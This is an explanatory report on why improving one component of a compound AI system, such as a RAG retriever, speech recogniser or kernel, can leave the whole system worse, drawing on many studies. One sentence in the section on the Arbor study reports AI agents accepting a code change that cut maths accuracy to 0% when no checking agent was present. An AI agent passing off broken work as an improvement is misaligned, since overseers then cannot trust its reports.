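# When better component scores lead to worse AI systems

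## Component scores and system scores

A compound AI system is usually defined as one that tackles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components", which can include repeated calls to a model, search components and outside tools (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024, *The shift from models to compound AI systems*). Examples include chatbots that search the web before they answer and most self-driving cars. Engineers often score each component on its own test set, and a new version that scores higher is an obvious candidate to replace the old one. The replacement often improves the whole system, but sometimes it makes the system less accurate, slower or less safe, even though the new component is better by its own measure.

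### An assistant with three parts

A company might give its staff an assistant that answers questions about its policies, such as how much parental leave they get or who has to approve a purchase. The assistant has three parts. A retriever searches the policy documents and returns five passages. A language model reads the question and the passages and writes an answer. A checker, which can be a second language model, blocks the answer if the passages do not support it.

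The first two parts make up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using passages fetched by a search component, the retriever. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes the usual mechanism. Software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It also turns the question into a vector, then gives the language model the chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. The retriever is upstream of the language model because its output is the model's input, and the checker is downstream of both.

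A component score measures one part of a system, tested on its own. For the retriever, it might be recall@5, the share of the relevant passages that appear in the first five results. You can compute it without running the language model, using a set of questions and a list of the relevant passages for each. For the checker, it might be how often its verdict agrees with a human's on a fixed set of answers.

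A system score measures how well the whole assistant does its task. Here, it is the number of correct answers, out of 1,000 staff questions, that reach the person who asked. If the checker wrongly blocks a correct answer, the system score goes down, but the retriever's recall does not change.

A system score usually has to cover more than accuracy. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) also reports response time and cost. One of its compound systems was 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the single-model system it replaced, but 60% faster and 71% cheaper. Whether that counts as better depends on what the owner wants. The company's checker raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a more careful checker could catch more errors and still be too slow to use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*,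 built a test system with quality checks between its parts and found that the checks added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request, most of it from checking the answer against the retrieved text.

Language researchers have older names for the two kinds of score. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call testing a component by itself intrinsic evaluation and testing it inside an application extrinsic evaluation. They say extrinsic evaluation is the only way to know whether improving a component will help the task, but that intrinsic measures exist because running large systems from end to end is often very expensive. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, give the example of a search engine that answers questions, where evaluators judge the grammatical analyser extrinsically by replacing it with another and seeing how well the engine answers.

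Component and system scores also apply to parts that the policy assistant lacks, such as a reward model, which gives an output a number that stands in for human preference. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025) that developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people or automatic checks have marked one as better. Developers then use it to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers from one. Its usual component score is accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher number, with ties counting as half. The system score is the quality of the final answers.

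An agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools and reading their results before the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight. To call a tool, the model writes a request to a program, such as a calculator or a search engine, and the surrounding software runs the program and returns the result. One can score an agent on how often it picks the right tool or on how often it finishes the job.

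### Reversal, no transfer and weak prediction

People base the strong claim that a better component made the system worse on quite different findings. The table below shows three of these findings for the policy assistant, using invented numbers. Each system score comes from the same 1,000 questions, and only the retriever changes.

| Finding | Retriever | Recall@5 | Questions answered correctly |
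|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | old | 80% | 74.0% |
| | new | 88% | 66.0% |
| No transfer | old | 80% | 74.0% |
| | new | 88% | 74.3% |
| Weak prediction | version 1 | 78% | 72% |
| | version 2 | 81% | 75% |
| | version 3 | 84% | 71% |
| | version 4 | 87% | 74% |
| | version 5 | 90% | 73% |

A reversal is a comparison in which the component score rises but the system score falls. Here the assistant gives 80 fewer correct answers in 1,000. Since nothing else changed, the drop comes from using the new retriever in this particular assistant. The same retriever might improve an assistant with a different language model.

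No transfer means that the component score rises and the system score does not measurably change. Three extra correct answers in 1,000 are within the noise, because a score of 74% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The eight-point gain in recall produced no improvement that the company can detect. That may be a good reason not to pay for the gain, but it is not evidence of harm or proof that the two retrievers are equivalent. A test of this size could miss a real loss of one point. The same result could also come from 50 answers going from right to wrong and 53 going from wrong to right, which is why a careful comparison counts the questions whose outcome changed.

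Prediction is weak when component scores are a poor guide to system scores across many versions. Across the five retrievers in the table, the correlation between recall and correct answers is 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 would be none. Recall is therefore a poor guide to which retriever to buy, but this doesn't show that higher recall does damage. Both scores rise from version 1 to version 2, while from version 2 to version 3 recall rises by three points and correct answers fall by four. That drop might be a reversal, but five versions make ten pairs, and the worst of ten is likely to look bad by chance. To support the claim of a reversal, the company would have to test versions 2 and 3 again on fresh questions.

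Only a reversal justifies saying that the better part made the system worse, and even then it matters whether the downstream models were retrained after the swap. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a "self-defeating improvement" more strictly, as one where the new part does better on its own test but at least one downstream model does worse even after being retrained to suit the new input. A company that replaces its retriever and leaves the language model and checker unchanged could see a reversal that retraining would have fixed. That is still a reversal, but it needs a different remedy from one that persists after retraining.

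A system can also get worse while every check on its parts passes, without any part having improved. Paul and Nandy open with such a case. A RAG system ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its answer quality had dropped from 0.82 to 0.59 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Rebuilding the search index had changed how the software scaled its vectors, and 40% of the top results were now irrelevant. The health checks covered response time, error rate and uptime, all of which were fine. The retriever had got worse, and a recall test would probably have caught it. People sometimes have cases like this in mind when they say that component tests mislead, but these cases differ from reversals, in which the recall score improves while the system gets worse.

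### Speech recognition in 2003

Reversals predate today's language models. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) studied a Microsoft Research system that took spoken questions about air travel, in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*. A speech recogniser turned the sound into words. An understanding component turned the words into a task, such as showing flights or finding ground transport, and slots, such as the departure and arrival cities.

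Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The authors note that many speech researchers they had talked to still believed that better word accuracy implied better understanding. They tested this belief by changing only the recogniser's language model, which estimates what word sequences are likely.

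The conventional system recognised speech using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, trained on 5,798 sentences. The alternative system used the understanding component's model for recognition as well. That model had the structure of the travel domain built in (which tasks exist, which slots each task has, ready-made grammars for things like dates), and it was trained on about 1,700 labelled sentences to recover meanings rather than predict words. Both systems used the same understanding component. Each processed 469 test sentences, first with a commercial recogniser and then with a slower research decoder that made fewer word errors.

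| Recogniser | Language model | Word errors | Task errors | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | trigram | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | understanding model | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Research | trigram | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Research | understanding model | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| None (human transcript) | none | – | 2.3% | 5.1% |

A reversal would occur if a team that runs the commercial recogniser with the understanding model installed a trigram model. The word error rate would fall from 12.0% to 8.2%, but task errors would rise from 5.6% to 7.9%.

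The reason is that some word errors change the meaning of a sentence and others don't. In one test sentence the caller asked for a flight "that flies" from Memphis to Tacoma, and the recogniser with the understanding model output "the flights" instead. This raised its word error rate, but the cities were correct and the meaning was preserved. The trigram model got that sentence right, but in another sentence it turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines" and so lost the name of the airline. *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech* had already calculated the difference in 1996, using the example of a caller who wants to go to Berlin. If the recogniser gets "want to" wrong but "Berlin" right, word accuracy is 66.7% and the system still understands the whole request. In the paper's opposite example, the only wrong word is the name of a city, so word accuracy is 75% but the accuracy of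 the meaning is halved.

The 2003 result rests on a small gap in task errors, about 11 sentences out of 469 on the commercial recogniser, and Wang and colleagues give no significance test. With the research decoder, the gap is about 14 on the same sentences, in the same direction. The result is weaker for slots, where the research decoder shrinks the difference to 0.2 points. That shows at most that fewer word errors did not bring fewer slot errors. A rougher version of the understanding model, without the statistical smoothing that covers unseen words, did worse than the trigram on slots with that decoder (10.3% against 9.0%) but still beat it on tasks. Wang and colleagues also observed that slot errors seem to follow word errors more closely once word errors are low. The winning language model probably also benefited from being the same model that did the understanding, which made the two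 parts unusually well matched.

The trigram model was much faster. With the research decoder, it took 1.5 times as long as the speech itself, while the smoothed understanding model took 1,200 times as long, so a caller who asked a three-second question would have waited an hour. The reversal holds for task accuracy, but the trigram model does far better on any system score that includes response time. A travel company in 2003 would have been right to install it.

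Speech researchers kept using word error rate. *Semantic Distance* (2021) calls it the predominant measure, again finds it a poor indicator for some language-understanding tasks, and proposes a measure based on meaning instead.

### Whether to install the part

Suppose a supplier offers the company with the policy assistant a retriever whose recall@5 is 88%, compared with 80% for its current one. The company can't tell from the supplier's figure whether to install the new retriever. It needs to compare the assistant's system score with each retriever, on the same questions and with the other parts set up as they will be in use. If it plans to adjust the language model or the checker to suit the new retriever, it should do so before the comparison, so that it tests the assistant its staff will get.

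A team has to choose the system score before it looks at the results. This includes deciding whether a slow correct answer counts as a success and whether a wrong answer about parental leave is worse than no answer. The team also has to know how small a loss its test could detect, or it will take "no measurable change" to mean that the new component is safe.

*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which describes twelve months of running such systems at a large business, reports that measuring each model's speed and error rate did not reveal system-level problems. Teams there could change one component inside the running system and isolate its effect. The policy assistant is much smaller, and running a few hundred real staff questions through it twice would be enough to reveal a loss as large as the one in the invented reversal.

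## How a better part can make the whole worse

Engineers often estimate a system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. If an agent has to get six steps right, and gets each one right 97% of the time, the estimate for the whole job is 0.97 to the sixth power, or about 83%. Raising one step to 99% lifts the estimate to about 85%, and no improvement to any step can lower it. Explaining why a better part sometimes makes the whole system worse therefore requires finding where this rule fails.

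### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that errors are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

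In the same coin example, improving one step can make the whole system worse. If both steps succeed only on heads, they succeed together 50% of the time. A new version of the first step that succeeds on every tails but only one in five heads raises that step's success rate to 60%. But the two steps now succeed together only 10% of the time, because the second step still succeeds only on heads. A related problem in medical statistics is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker of health but harms the patient.

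Agents can also do much better than the rule predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) measured how often 19 language models completed single jobs, such as renewing an expired login, on simulated web services. They then gave the models chains of up to 20 jobs, some of which depended on earlier ones. For chains of 20, multiplying the single-job rates predicts 41.4% success, but the models achieved 74.4% (leaving out two services with many chains that no model completed). Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checked only the last job and the earlier ones that mattered for it. Wan and colleagues also think a model that completes the early jobs on a service is more likely to complete the later ones.

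The other assumption is that a downstream part works equally well whatever it receives. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat the product as only a baseline, since an agent can recover from an early mistake or build on it. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and the error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures show later steps going wrong because of what they received, but they don't show how often agents recover, because runs that recover usually succeed and are left out of the sample.

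The second assumption is the one an upgrade is most likely to break, because a new upstream part changes what the downstream part receives. The downstream part may then do worse even though its input is more accurate. The cause and the possible fixes depend on whether the team retrains the downstream part.

### When the downstream part stays the same

Suppose a delivery company estimates travel times by averaging two models, one always two minutes too high and the other always two minutes too low. For a 30-minute trip, they give 32 and 28, and the average is exactly right. An engineer then corrects the first model so that it gives 30. That model no longer has any error, but the average is now 29, which is one minute too low.

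Errors can cancel without anyone at the company having planned it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how models come to depend on each other's faults. It calls the general problem entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one example, a model takes a miscalibrated signal as input. The model has probably adjusted to the miscalibration during training, so if another team corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model's predictions suddenly shift.

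Teams sometimes build this dependence on purpose. A team that has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one may train a small second model to correct the first one's output. It may then train a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade and warn that it can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the system worse. They write from experience and give no measurements.

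In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of improving one part of a fixed system, a program that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the photograph, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph, and a reranker chose the best one. The researchers paid people to correct one component's output at a time, which let them test a nearly perfect component without building one. They then fed the corrected output to the unchanged components after it and asked other people to judge the captions.

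On 1,000 images, people found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. Correcting the detector's nouns raised this to 69.1%, but correcting its verbs lowered it to 57.1%. The language model often couldn't make a sensible sentence from the right verb, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting both nouns and verbs gave 68.0%, slightly less than correcting the nouns alone.

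The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is seven images in 1,000, so the verb result is best described as no transfer over the whole set. Individual images do show reversals. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing the computer from the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. Correcting the reranker's choices raised satisfactory captions to 73.6%, a larger gain than from correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to be the most useful part to improve.

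Pipelines built from language models have a similar problem. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) studied a customer-service agent for a simulated shop, in which successive model calls rewrite the customer's request, plan, pick a tool and write the reply. The call that picks the tool, known as the router, caused the most failures. Yet correcting the router through its prompt consistently made the agent worse, while correcting the rewriter made it better. The paper's explanation is that the modules had adapted to each other's language. Because the experiment changed prompts rather than swapping in a router with a higher component score, it is evidence more about where to intervene than about better component scores making systems worse.

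Better parts usually do help, even when everything around them stays fixed. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, found that system performance is "often monotonic" in the performance of each module, meaning that it rises or stays level as the module gets better. Their method uses this by going through the modules in turn and giving each one the language model that performs best there. It beat using one model for every module by 5% to 70%. In one test, the system had to find an entry in a table and then solve the sum in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found every entry but got the sums wrong, Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse, and the two together answered everything correctly.

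That result supports component scores less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues scored the modules as parts of the whole system. They gave another language model the question, the right answer and every module's output, and asked it how well each module had done. Their formula can also include whether the whole system got the answer right. A supplier's recall figure contains none of this information. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions do not always hold, including the assumption that a better model in one module never hurts another.

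### When the downstream part is retrained

Retraining would fix the delivery company's problem if the software that combines the two estimates can learn new weights. The software would learn to rely on the corrected model, and the error would go back to zero. If the software can only take a plain average, retraining has nothing to adjust and the error stays.

Wu and colleagues asked when improving one model still makes another worse after retraining. They describe a system as a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow carries one model's output to another as input. The arrows never form a loop. Each model has a fixed test and a test loss, which measures its error on that test. A self-defeating improvement lowers one model's loss but raises the loss of a model downstream, even after the team retrains the downstream model with the same learning method as before.

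To explain how this can happen, they split the gap between the downstream model's error and the lowest error achievable on its task into three amounts.

- **Upstream error** is the part that even an ideal downstream model couldn't avoid, because the upstream model's output lacks something it needs.
- **Downstream approximation error** is the extra error that arises because the team's chosen type of downstream model can't represent the ideal one.
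- **Downstream estimation error** is the further error that arises because training uses limited data and imperfect methods, and so misses the best model of that type.

The total error can rise only if at least one of its three terms rises. Suppose the terms start at 6, 1 and 2 points, for a total of 9. A new upstream model might cut the first to 3 but raise the second to 5, bringing the total to 10. The system would then perform worse even though the new model supplies better information.

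Upstream error can rise because the two models are scored on different things, which Wu and colleagues call loss mismatch. For example, the word error rate used for the speech recognisers of 2003 counted a wrong "that" as heavily as a wrong city. Similarly, a retriever's recall does not account for hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but lack the answer. A reward model's accuracy does not measure how widely its scores vary, which affects how fast a policy learns from them.

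Upstream error can also rise because the two tests cover different cases, a problem called distribution mismatch. An image model that learns to separate cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream model that identifies breeds would then have little information for telling them apart, even after repeated retraining. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result, in which some training techniques made image networks more accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, but less useful for other recognition tasks.

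They illustrate approximation error with an upstream model that predicts the position of points on a plane and a downstream model that separates red points from green ones with a straight line. A more accurate upstream model can make the points harder to separate. If the red points really form a ring around the green ones, an upstream model that wrongly shifts the whole ring to one side lets a straight line separate the colours perfectly. A better upstream model puts the ring back around the green points, and then no straight line can separate the colours.

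In the estimation error case, the downstream model can fit curves but has only six labelled examples. After the upgrade, the model can still represent a good curve, but that curve is more complicated than the old one, and six examples are too few to find it.

When a system has two upstream models, upgrading one can also leave the pair badly matched, because the best version of one depends on what the other does. Wu and colleagues call this mismatch upstream compatibility error and count it as part of the upstream error. It can rise when errors that used to cancel no longer do, or when the improved model becomes so similar to the other that it adds nothing. The researchers suggest this could happen with models that predict advertising clicks and purchases, which learn from related data because a purchase can only follow a click.

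Sculley and colleagues had made the same point about ensembles, which combine several models' predictions and work well largely because the models make different mistakes. A simple example shows how retraining one model can therefore make an ensemble worse. If two estimators have independent errors that average out to zero, with typical sizes (standard deviations) of 3 and 2, the typical error of their plain average is 1.80, and with the best possible weights it is 1.66. Suppose retraining then reduces the worse estimator's typical error from 3 to 2, a third less, but leaves it making exactly the same mistakes as the other. The combined error rises to 2, and no choice of weights can reduce it, because the two estimates are now always identical.

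The remedy depends on which kind of error grew:

| What the upgrade made worse | Does retraining on the same data repair it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the old part's errors | Often | Restoring the old part |
| Upstream error | No | Choosing the upstream part by a test that counts the errors that matter downstream |
| Approximation error | No | A more flexible downstream model |
| Estimation error | No | More training data, or data closer to the task |
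| Compatibility error between two upstream parts | No | Changing the other upstream part too |

### Detecting cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested the retrained case on the kind of system a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph a street, and an upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two pictures. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so software can convert disparity into distance and build a three-dimensional map. One downstream model finds cars in the map and another finds pedestrians.

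The researchers trained two versions of the upstream model on KITTI, a public set of driving images. They trained the old version to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The component score was the average disparity error, which was lower for the new version, at 1.21 against 1.28. They trained fresh detectors of two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, for each version. The system score was average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The table shows average precision for three-dimensional boxes around the objects.

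| Detector | Trained on | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | all distances | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | all distances | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | all distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | all distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | within 20 m | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | within 20 m | 44.10 | 46.14 |

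Both car detectors got worse by about one point, probably because of loss mismatch. The new model cut the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 for points within 20 metres, but the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 for points further away. Most cars in the images are fairly far away, and a small disparity error means a large distance error for a far object, so the new model lost accuracy where it mattered most for detecting cars. The component test also contributed, because the team might not have counted the new model as an improvement if it had scored the upstream models on distance, which the old one had learned to get right.

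With the new upstream model, the Point-RCNN pedestrian detector lost almost seven points, even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Frustum PointNet stayed level on three-dimensional boxes but lost 2.2 points on positions seen from above. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included distant pedestrians whose outlines the new model had made noisier. When they retrained the detectors without those pedestrians, both did better with the new upstream model than with the old one.

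This second experiment traces the loss to the downstream part's training, and retraining repaired it once the team changed the data. Even then, the upgrade was not worthwhile in every case. With Point-RCNN, the new upstream model and better training data scored 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 scored with the old model and old data. With Frustum PointNet, the same change raised the score by about three points.

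The car result is less certain because the losses are small and reported without error bars, although they appear for both designs and both scoring methods. The detectors had plenty of room to improve, since Point-RCNN scored 68.06 on cars when given true disparities instead of estimates. A good enough upstream model would clearly have helped, so the problem was this particular improvement.

### When the rest of the system adapts

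Wu and colleagues use a graph in which a downstream model changes only when someone retrains it. Many deployed systems also contain software and people that respond to a new part on their own. Their responses matter even for speed upgrades, whose effects look easy to calculate.

Amdahl's law is the usual way to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a system. If a part takes a fraction *f* of the run time and becomes *s* times as fast, the system becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Like the product rule, the law assumes that everything else stays the same, and it never predicts that a faster part will slow the system down.

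In *Arbor*, Prakriya, Hou and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to speed up the software that runs large language models on AMD chips. In one case, a part that took 13.5% of the run time became 1.26 times as fast. Amdahl's law predicts a gain of 2.9% for the whole system (1 / (0.865 + 0.107) = 1.029). The measured gain was 1.5%, about half the predicted gain.

A program called the scheduler groups users' requests into batches so that the chip can process them together. When one part gets faster, requests finish at different times than before, and the scheduler can form different batches as a result. The other 86.5% of the work may then take longer, and the law has no term for this slowdown.

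The study also found that 39% of the agents' improvements to kernels, the small programs that do the chip's calculations, reduced the throughput of the full system. One new kernel was as fast as expected on its own test, but it needed a different layout for data in memory. This slowed other steps and disabled an optimisation elsewhere, and throughput fell by 1.2%. Other falls were much larger, at 38% and 35%. Another piece of code did well on a single chip but repeatedly crashed the system when several chips started up together.

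These figures come from agents trying many changes to software that engineers had already tuned, so the share of reversals may be lower in systems that are easier to improve. Many of the faster kernels did speed up the full system. On one model, kernels that ran 8% to 27% faster raised total throughput by 7%. Because the agents tested each change in the full system and undid those that failed, they finished with throughput 40% to 193% higher across six models. In one run without the agent that checked the measurements, the other agents accepted a change that cut accuracy on a set of maths problems to 0%.

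Users also adapt when a component changes. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page where one system selects the products and another selects the reviews shown beside them. The two systems exchange no data. But if the reviews get better, visitors click on different products, and the product system learns from those clicks. Testing the new review system on last month's clicks would not detect this, because visitors made those clicks while seeing the old reviews.

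## Replacing the retriever

Most teams that test a retriever on its own use scores that predate language models, such as recall@k and nDCG. Researchers designed these scores for a person reading down a list of search results. A language model uses the results differently, so a retriever can improve on both scores while returning results that are harder for the model to answer from.

### What recall and nDCG reward

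Recall@k counts only the relevant passages among the first k results, so the irrelevant ones don't affect it. It also can't fall as k grows, because a longer list contains everything in the shorter one.

nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) takes account of order as well. In its usual form, a relevant passage at rank *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 at the top of the list, 0.63 in second place and 0.39 in fifth. The score is the total divided by the highest total that any order could have earned. If a question has only one relevant passage, moving it from fifth place to first raises nDCG from 0.39 to 1. Irrelevant passages earn nothing, and they cost nothing unless they push a relevant one down.

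These rules suit human readers. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu et al., 2025) explains that people start at the top of the list, pay less attention further down and quickly dismiss results that don't help. Even for people, relevance was only a stand-in for usefulness. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) traces the distinction to a 1971 paper by William Cooper, which separated whether a document is on the topic from whether it helps the person who asked. Search researchers mostly optimised for relevance because it is easier to label.

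A language model in a RAG system takes in all k retrieved passages, relevant or not. Trappolini and colleagues measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving a model the question and that passage alone, with the option to decline. The more likely the model is to answer, the more distracting the passage. They then gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Recall and nDCG are the same whether the four are weak or strong distractors, but Llama 70B answered 90.3% of questions correctly with weak distractors and 83.5% with strong ones. The other five models lost between 5 and 9 points.

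Strong distractors of this kind are called hard negatives. For the policy assistant, an example is a passage on leave for birth parents when the question is about adoption. The passage has the right vocabulary and the right kind of number, but the number is wrong for this question.

### Better retrievers find harder negatives

A retriever that is good at finding passages like the answer also tends to make mistakes that look like the answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, tested whether these mistakes hurt the model. They gave three language models one passage that contained the answer and a growing number that did not. The extra passages came from e5, a retriever that compares vectors; BM25, an older method that matches words; a third retriever; or random sampling. On the main set of questions, e5 had a recall@40 of 0.90 and BM25 had 0.73.

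Accuracy generally fell as the researchers added passages, and it fell further when those passages were e5's mistakes rather than BM25's. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. Results were similar on a second set of questions, where recall@40 was 0.85 for e5 and 0.57 for BM25.

Adding passages also lengthens the prompt, which could itself hurt performance. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the effect of length from that of the passages' content, using the small model Phi-2. Given only a 50-word excerpt containing the answer, Phi-2 matched the reference answer exactly on 52.5% of questions. Adding 19 hard negatives lowered this to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of the 19 with excerpts that BM25 had ranked far lower, while keeping the prompt about the same length, raised it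 to 30.5%.

The swap therefore recovered 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost. The remaining loss could come from the longer prompt or from the four hard negatives that were still included. A second small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell from 51.5% to 22.0% and then rose to 26.5%, though chance could explain that rise. With 80-word excerpts, its exact-match score didn't recover at all, perhaps because longer excerpts make it clearer which one holds the answer.

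The effect also appears in somewhat larger models. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (Hua, Castellucci et al., 2026) compared two prompts for each of 2,889 questions. Both prompts contained the document with the answer. One added the four documents that a retriever ranked highest among the rest, and the other added four random documents. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.0% with the retrieved documents and 91.4% with the random ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.3% and 88.2%.

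In all of these experiments, the researchers included the answer in the model's input. The experiments therefore leave out the main benefit of a better retriever, which is that it finds the answer more often. They show that near-misses do harm, but they can't show that a better retriever makes a system worse on balance.

### How much distraction cancels a gain in recall

Suppose each question to the policy assistant has one relevant passage, and the assistant never answers correctly without it. If we ignore the checker, the share of correct answers is then recall multiplied by reading accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly when the passage has been retrieved.

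The invented reversal at the start of this report could happen this way. With the old retriever, recall is 80% and the model's reading accuracy is 92.5%, so the system answers 74% of questions correctly. The new retriever raises recall to 88%, but its near-misses cut reading accuracy to 75%, so the system answers only 66% correctly. The two retrievers would tie if reading accuracy with the new one fell to 84.1%, a drop of 8.4 points.

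A drop of 17.5 points would be very large. In the experiments above, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points when strong distractors replaced weak ones or top-ranked documents replaced random ones, and the mistakes of two real retrievers probably differ less in how distracting they are. So distraction alone will rarely cancel an eight-point gain in recall. A two-point gain is much easier to cancel, since that takes a drop of only 2.3 points in reading accuracy.

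Better recall helps less if the model can answer some questions from memory. For those questions, retrieving the right passage doesn't improve the answer, and the distractors retrieved with it can still make the answer worse.

### Reversals with real retrievers

A study that ran many retrievers through complete systems is the best place to look for a net reversal. *Beyond Relevance* by Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), a different paper from the one by Zhang and colleagues, did this with 15 combinations of retrievers and rerankers, which are second models that reorder the first results. The systems wrote reports on 19 topics from news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Assessors had listed the facts, or "nuggets", that a good report should contain, and coverage was the share of these that the report included with a proper citation.

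In one reported case with Qwen3-8B Embed as the retriever, a reranker improved every retrieval score but lowered coverage in all four systems tested. α-nDCG is a version of nDCG that gives less credit for facts that have already appeared higher in the list.

| Score | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG for relevance | 0.390 | 0.468 |
| nDCG for nuggets | 0.819 | 0.860 |
| α-nDCG for nuggets | 0.627 | 0.691 |
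| Share of nuggets in the top 20 results | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Coverage, system with one search | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| Coverage, system with three searches | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Coverage, system with ten searches | 60.8% | 58.3% |
| Coverage, system that searches repeatedly | 56.0% | 53.2% |

This fits the definition of a reversal, but the test covered only 19 topics and the study reports no significance test. The same reranker also improved every retrieval score for the other four retrievers. For those four, coverage rose in ten comparisons, fell in five and stayed level in one. With five retrievers to choose from, one could easily do badly by chance.

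A second task, answering short questions, showed a much larger fall. Adding the reranker to BM25 cut coverage from 51.2% to 26.3% in the three-search system, while the other two systems tested improved slightly. The drop looks more like the result of a failed run than of distraction. Samuel and colleagues cite the low score as an example of how noisy whole-system tests are.

The evidence on agents that search repeatedly is thin. In the study's repeated-search system, a language model reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again. The system's coverage was highest, at 57.4%, with reranked BM25, one of the weakest combinations by retrieval score. Coverage was 49.0% with three retrievers combined and the same reranker, even though that setup beat reranked BM25 on all four retrieval scores. But this pair is the most extreme of 105 possible pairs, so chance may explain the difference.

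The choice of system score can also determine whether a result counts as a reversal. In a third task, a system used videos to write articles about news events. Adding a reranker improved the search results for all five retrievers. For four of them, the articles then covered 1.4 to 2.6 points less of the expected information, but their factual accuracy rose by 3 to 10 points. Samuel and colleagues think the model had already learned about these events in training, so the videos mainly helped it check its facts.

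Increasing k produces clearer reversals because recall can't fall as k grows, so any drop in accuracy is a reversal. When Jin and colleagues gave four models more and more of e5's results, accuracy first rose and then either fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped slightly.

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) covers a harder task, judging claims by US presidential candidates using Reddit posts. Going from one post to five cut DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 66.9% to 57.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 70.1% to 68.6%. Two other models also got worse, while four improved by up to two points. The share of claims for which the search returned at least one misleading post rose from 21.3% to 44.8%. The researchers chose Reddit because it contains misinformation, so an ordinary document collection should reduce accuracy less.

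### Scores designed for language models

If recall and nDCG ignore distraction, one remedy is a score that includes it. Trappolini and colleagues propose UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain). For each passage, they take the probability that the model answers when it sees only that passage. This counts in the passage's favour if it is relevant and against it if it isn't. The formula is

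UDCG = σ(*P* − *N*/3)

where *P* is the sum of the probabilities for relevant passages divided by k, *N* is the same for irrelevant passages, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weight of one third is adjustable, but it worked well across their tests.

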